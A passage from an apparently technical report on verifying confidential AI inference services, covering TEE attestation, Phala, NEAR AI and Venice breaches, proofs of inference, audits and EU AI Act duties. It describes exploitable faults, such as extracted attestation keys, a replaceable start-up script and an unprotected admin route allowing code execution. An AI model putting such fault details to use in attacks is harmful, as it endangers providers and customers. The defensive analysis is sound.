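| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |

The last row matters most to a busy provider, which would lose about 3% of its output. Newer figures come from vendors and don't agree. In a press release about Phala's service, OLLM (2025) puts the overhead at 0.5% to 5%, while Phala gives 5% to 15%. Neither describes a test set-up. The overhead could also be different for a large model spread over many chips than for a small one on a single chip, because data has to move between the chips securely.

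Performance is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service. The service is meant to keep prompts private, but the same reports could also show which model is running.

#### Who has physical access

Attestation moves trust from the provider to the chip's manufacturer, but a provider that owns the machine can still attack the chip. According to Phala's summary of the WireTap research, researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel's older SGX technology with equipment costing less than \$1,000. Anyone with such a key can forge a report for software that isn't running. A later attack, TEE.fail, targeted newer servers, including those with Intel's current TDX technology. Phala (2025) pointed out that TEE.fail requires physical access, but conceded that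 attestation alone doesn't prove where a workload runs.

A provider suspected of substituting models may own the building where the machine runs, which would give it physical access that a remote hacker rarely has. It would help if a separate cloud company housed the machine and vouched for it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google Cloud's attestation contained no real endorsement from the operator. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild Google's firmware to compare its hash, because Google builds it with proprietary tools.

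### Phala's breaches in 2026

Phala sells access to models on confidential hardware, and attackers got into its systems twice in 2026. The Dragos test, described in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), revealed the later breach. Enter.co reports that, according to Phala, an attacker compromised a server for the model DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731. The server handled requests from OpenRouter on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. The attacker also took application credentials from the affected virtual machines.

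Phala's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* page advertises the model as running in a TEE, with signed receipts and an "attested upstream". But Miller writes that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker also needed to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE didn't protect. Miller concludes that a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack.

These accounts of Phala's explanation are second-hand, and it is unclear whether the server could have passed an attestation check at the time. If it couldn't, another part of the service sent it prompts without requiring a valid report. If it could, the check accepted a configuration it should have rejected. In the first case, a customer's own check would have helped if it covered the model server and not just the gateway in front of it. In the second case, the customer would also have needed a list of safe versions.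 Customers who came through OpenRouter had probably left such checks to others.

The June breach was different because the attacker's code ran inside the TEE. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains that a programming error let anyone who knew a machine's ID replace its start-up script. The attacker used this to copy secrets from about 100 confidential machines. Phala says the hardware and attestation chain were unaffected. This is compatible with the leak, since the hardware was protecting a machine that ran the wrong script. If the measurement covered that script, a customer with a list of accepted hashes could have refused to connect. The attack lasted about a day, and a customer noticed it before Phala did.

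Software can match its published hash and still be unsafe. NEAR AI, another provider of confidential inference, served models with a program called SGLang, which had an administrative route for updating weights that could run incoming data as code. Miller reports that NEAR never set the password for this route, and that between 6 and 8 November an attacker reached an administrative route through a second fault. Checking the hash would not have protected NEAR, because the published version contained the fault.

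### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A *cryptographic proof of inference* shows, without relying on trusted hardware, that a reply follows from a given input and the weights the provider has committed to. The provider first publishes this *commitment*, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, checking it reveals nothing else about the weights.

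Checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. A language model spends most of its time multiplying matrices. Suppose a provider claims that $C = AB$, where each matrix has $n$ rows and columns. A checker can choose a random vector $r$ and test whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

For $n = 4{,}096$, the standard way of recomputing $AB$ takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this test takes about 50 million. A wrong $C$ will almost certainly fail if $r$ comes from a large enough set of numbers. Practical systems use related shortcuts but also have to hide the weights and handle operations other than multiplication, so producing the proof takes a lot of computation.

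Cai and colleagues say the main drawback for large models is the computation that proofs require. They cite zkLLM, which in 2024 reported proving an inference by a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. They also cite zkPyTorch, which in 2025 reported about 150 seconds per token for a Llama 3 model. At that rate, a 500-token reply would take about 21 hours. The two systems ran on different hardware, and newer ones are probably faster.

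The models customers use have also grown. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 uses 13 billion parameters for each token, about as many as the larger zkLLM model, but it selects them from its 284 billion. A proof would also have to show that the model's internal gate had selected the right parameters.

Proving a random sample of replies would be much more practical. The provider would sign a hash of every reply, together with the random numbers used to generate it, and an auditor would later choose which replies it had to prove. If another model had written 5% of the replies, a random sample of 59 would again have a 95% chance of including one of those, and the provider couldn't produce a valid proof for it. At 15 minutes each, 59 proofs would take less than 15 hours. Choosing the replies afterwards would also solve a problem with statistical tests, because the provider wouldn't know which requests to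 treat honestly until it had answered them.

A proof doesn't keep the prompt private, since the provider can still read it. It also doesn't show that the committed weights are the ones the provider advertised, unless a trustworthy party has tested those weights and published the commitment to them. If the provider keeps part of the input secret, customers learn only that the model produced the reply under hidden instructions.

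### Linking several components

A divided system needs a proof or attestation for every call, and a record of how the calls fit together. Suppose company X runs the ferry planner and its memory store, company Y runs the accident worker, and company Z runs the sailings worker. The record could have five entries:

| Entry | Company | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | X | User's request | Two subtasks |
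| 2. Accident search | Y | First subtask | Accident list and short report |
| 3. Sailings search | Z | Second subtask | Report |
| 4. Memory read | X | Planner's request for the list | Accident list |
| 5. Final call | X | User's request, plan, both reports and accident list | Answer |

Each entry would contain hashes of its inputs and outputs, the identity of its software and weights, and a random number shared by every entry in the run. The shared number would prevent anyone from inserting an entry from another customer's request. The customer's software would then check that the accident list has the same hash in entries 2, 4 and 5, and check every other connection in the same way. It would also check that the last output matches the answer the customer received.

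Suppose entry 4 is missing and entry 5 gives only a single hash of its whole input. Company X could have removed one of operator B's accidents from the store before the final call, and the proofs for all the model calls would still be valid. The customer would know which model compared the operators, but not whether it had read the list that worker 1 wrote.

A complete chain also doesn't prove that nothing else happened. If X secretly sent the request to a fourth company and ignored the result, all five entries would look the same. To rule this out, X would have to attest its harness, including the rules that limit which outside services it can contact. If Y offers attestation but Z only signs its report, the sailing figures still depend on trusting Z.

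A small unprotected connection can undermine the rest of a protected system. Miller describes such a fault, found by another researcher, in the end-to-end encryption of Venice, a reseller of confidential inference. The key for encrypting the answer travelled outside the protected part of the request, and Venice's server rewrote that key every time. An insider could have substituted another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed the fault.

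Phala's receipts already connect a gateway to the machine that runs the model, and they use one format for several providers. They cover two machines for an ordinary request, but a system like the ferry example would also need entries for the plan and the memory read. The ferry system makes nine model calls, so cryptographic proofs at 15 minutes each would take two and a quarter hours if the companies produced them one after another. Signatures or attestation are far more realistic for routine use.

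### Outside auditors

An auditor with access to the source code, hidden instructions and logs can check things that can't be verified with a hash, such as whether a router sends difficult questions to the advertised model or whether a planner starts as many workers as the customer pays for. The public usually has to trust the auditor's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

Audits of confidential inference are still rare. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, a 2025 review of dstack, a component they share. In the first phase, zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* examined which attackers the design was meant to resist, how the machines communicated, and how someone might gain extra privileges. It couldn't have caught NEAR's later failure to set a password in its own configuration.

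Volunteers came closer to preventing the NEAR attack. A company called teemoon reviewed dozens of NEAR's software releases and noted in August that SGLang's administrative routes required no password, but it missed both the route that could run code and the fault that let outsiders reach it.

An audit also goes out of date as soon as the provider changes its software. If the auditor publishes the hash of the version it inspected, customers can use attestation to check whether that version is still running.

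### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, but different groups receive different information:

| Recipient | Information | Does it describe components? |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Annex XI: architecture, number of parameters, training process and data, among other things | Only for models with systemic risk, where applicable |
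| Companies that build the model into their own AI systems | Annex XII: architecture, number of parameters, input limits, and how the model interacts with outside hardware and software | Only that interaction |
| The public | A summary of the training content | No |

"Architecture" in both lists refers to the model's own design. The second section of Annex XI comes closer to covering the systems described here, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to describe how software components build on or feed into each other. Regulators who receive this description must keep it confidential, and neither business customers nor the public have a right to it. Free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from both annexes.

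A business that only subscribes to a chat service doesn't qualify for the Annex XII information. The Act requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but they don't have to name the model. The duties in the table apply to *models*, so they don't clearly cover an orchestrator that combines other companies' models. For AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, Annex IV requires a description of how the components fit together, but this too is for the authorities.

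The provider's documents describe a design and wouldn't show which components handled a particular reply. The Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. This power could reveal a false description of a service, but customers can't use it.

### Objections from providers

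The hash of a model's weights reveals nothing useful about them, so trade secrecy is a weak reason not to publish it. Providers have a stronger reason to keep the inference program secret, which Cai and colleagues' design requires them to publish, because a company's low prices may depend on faster software. An auditor could inspect the closed program and publish its hash, if customers are willing to trust the auditor.

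Providers can also argue that openness helps attackers, and the breaches partly support this. The attacker in June collected machine IDs from a public list and from sources such as public attestation data. Phala replied, correctly, that an ID was never meant to give access to a machine. The fault was the missing ownership check, but the public data still made targets easier to find. Publishing code improves security only if the provider acts on what reviewers find. In NEAR's case, anyone could read the configuration without a password, including teemoon, which published its warning about three months before the attack.

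Detailed records of every call could help a competitor copy a planner or an attacker find the limits of a safety classifier. To prevent this, a provider could give the customer only a signed hash of each record and show the contents to an auditor or a court if a dispute arose. It would have to add a long random string to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, if a record contained only one of ten possible model names, anyone could hash all ten and see which one matched.
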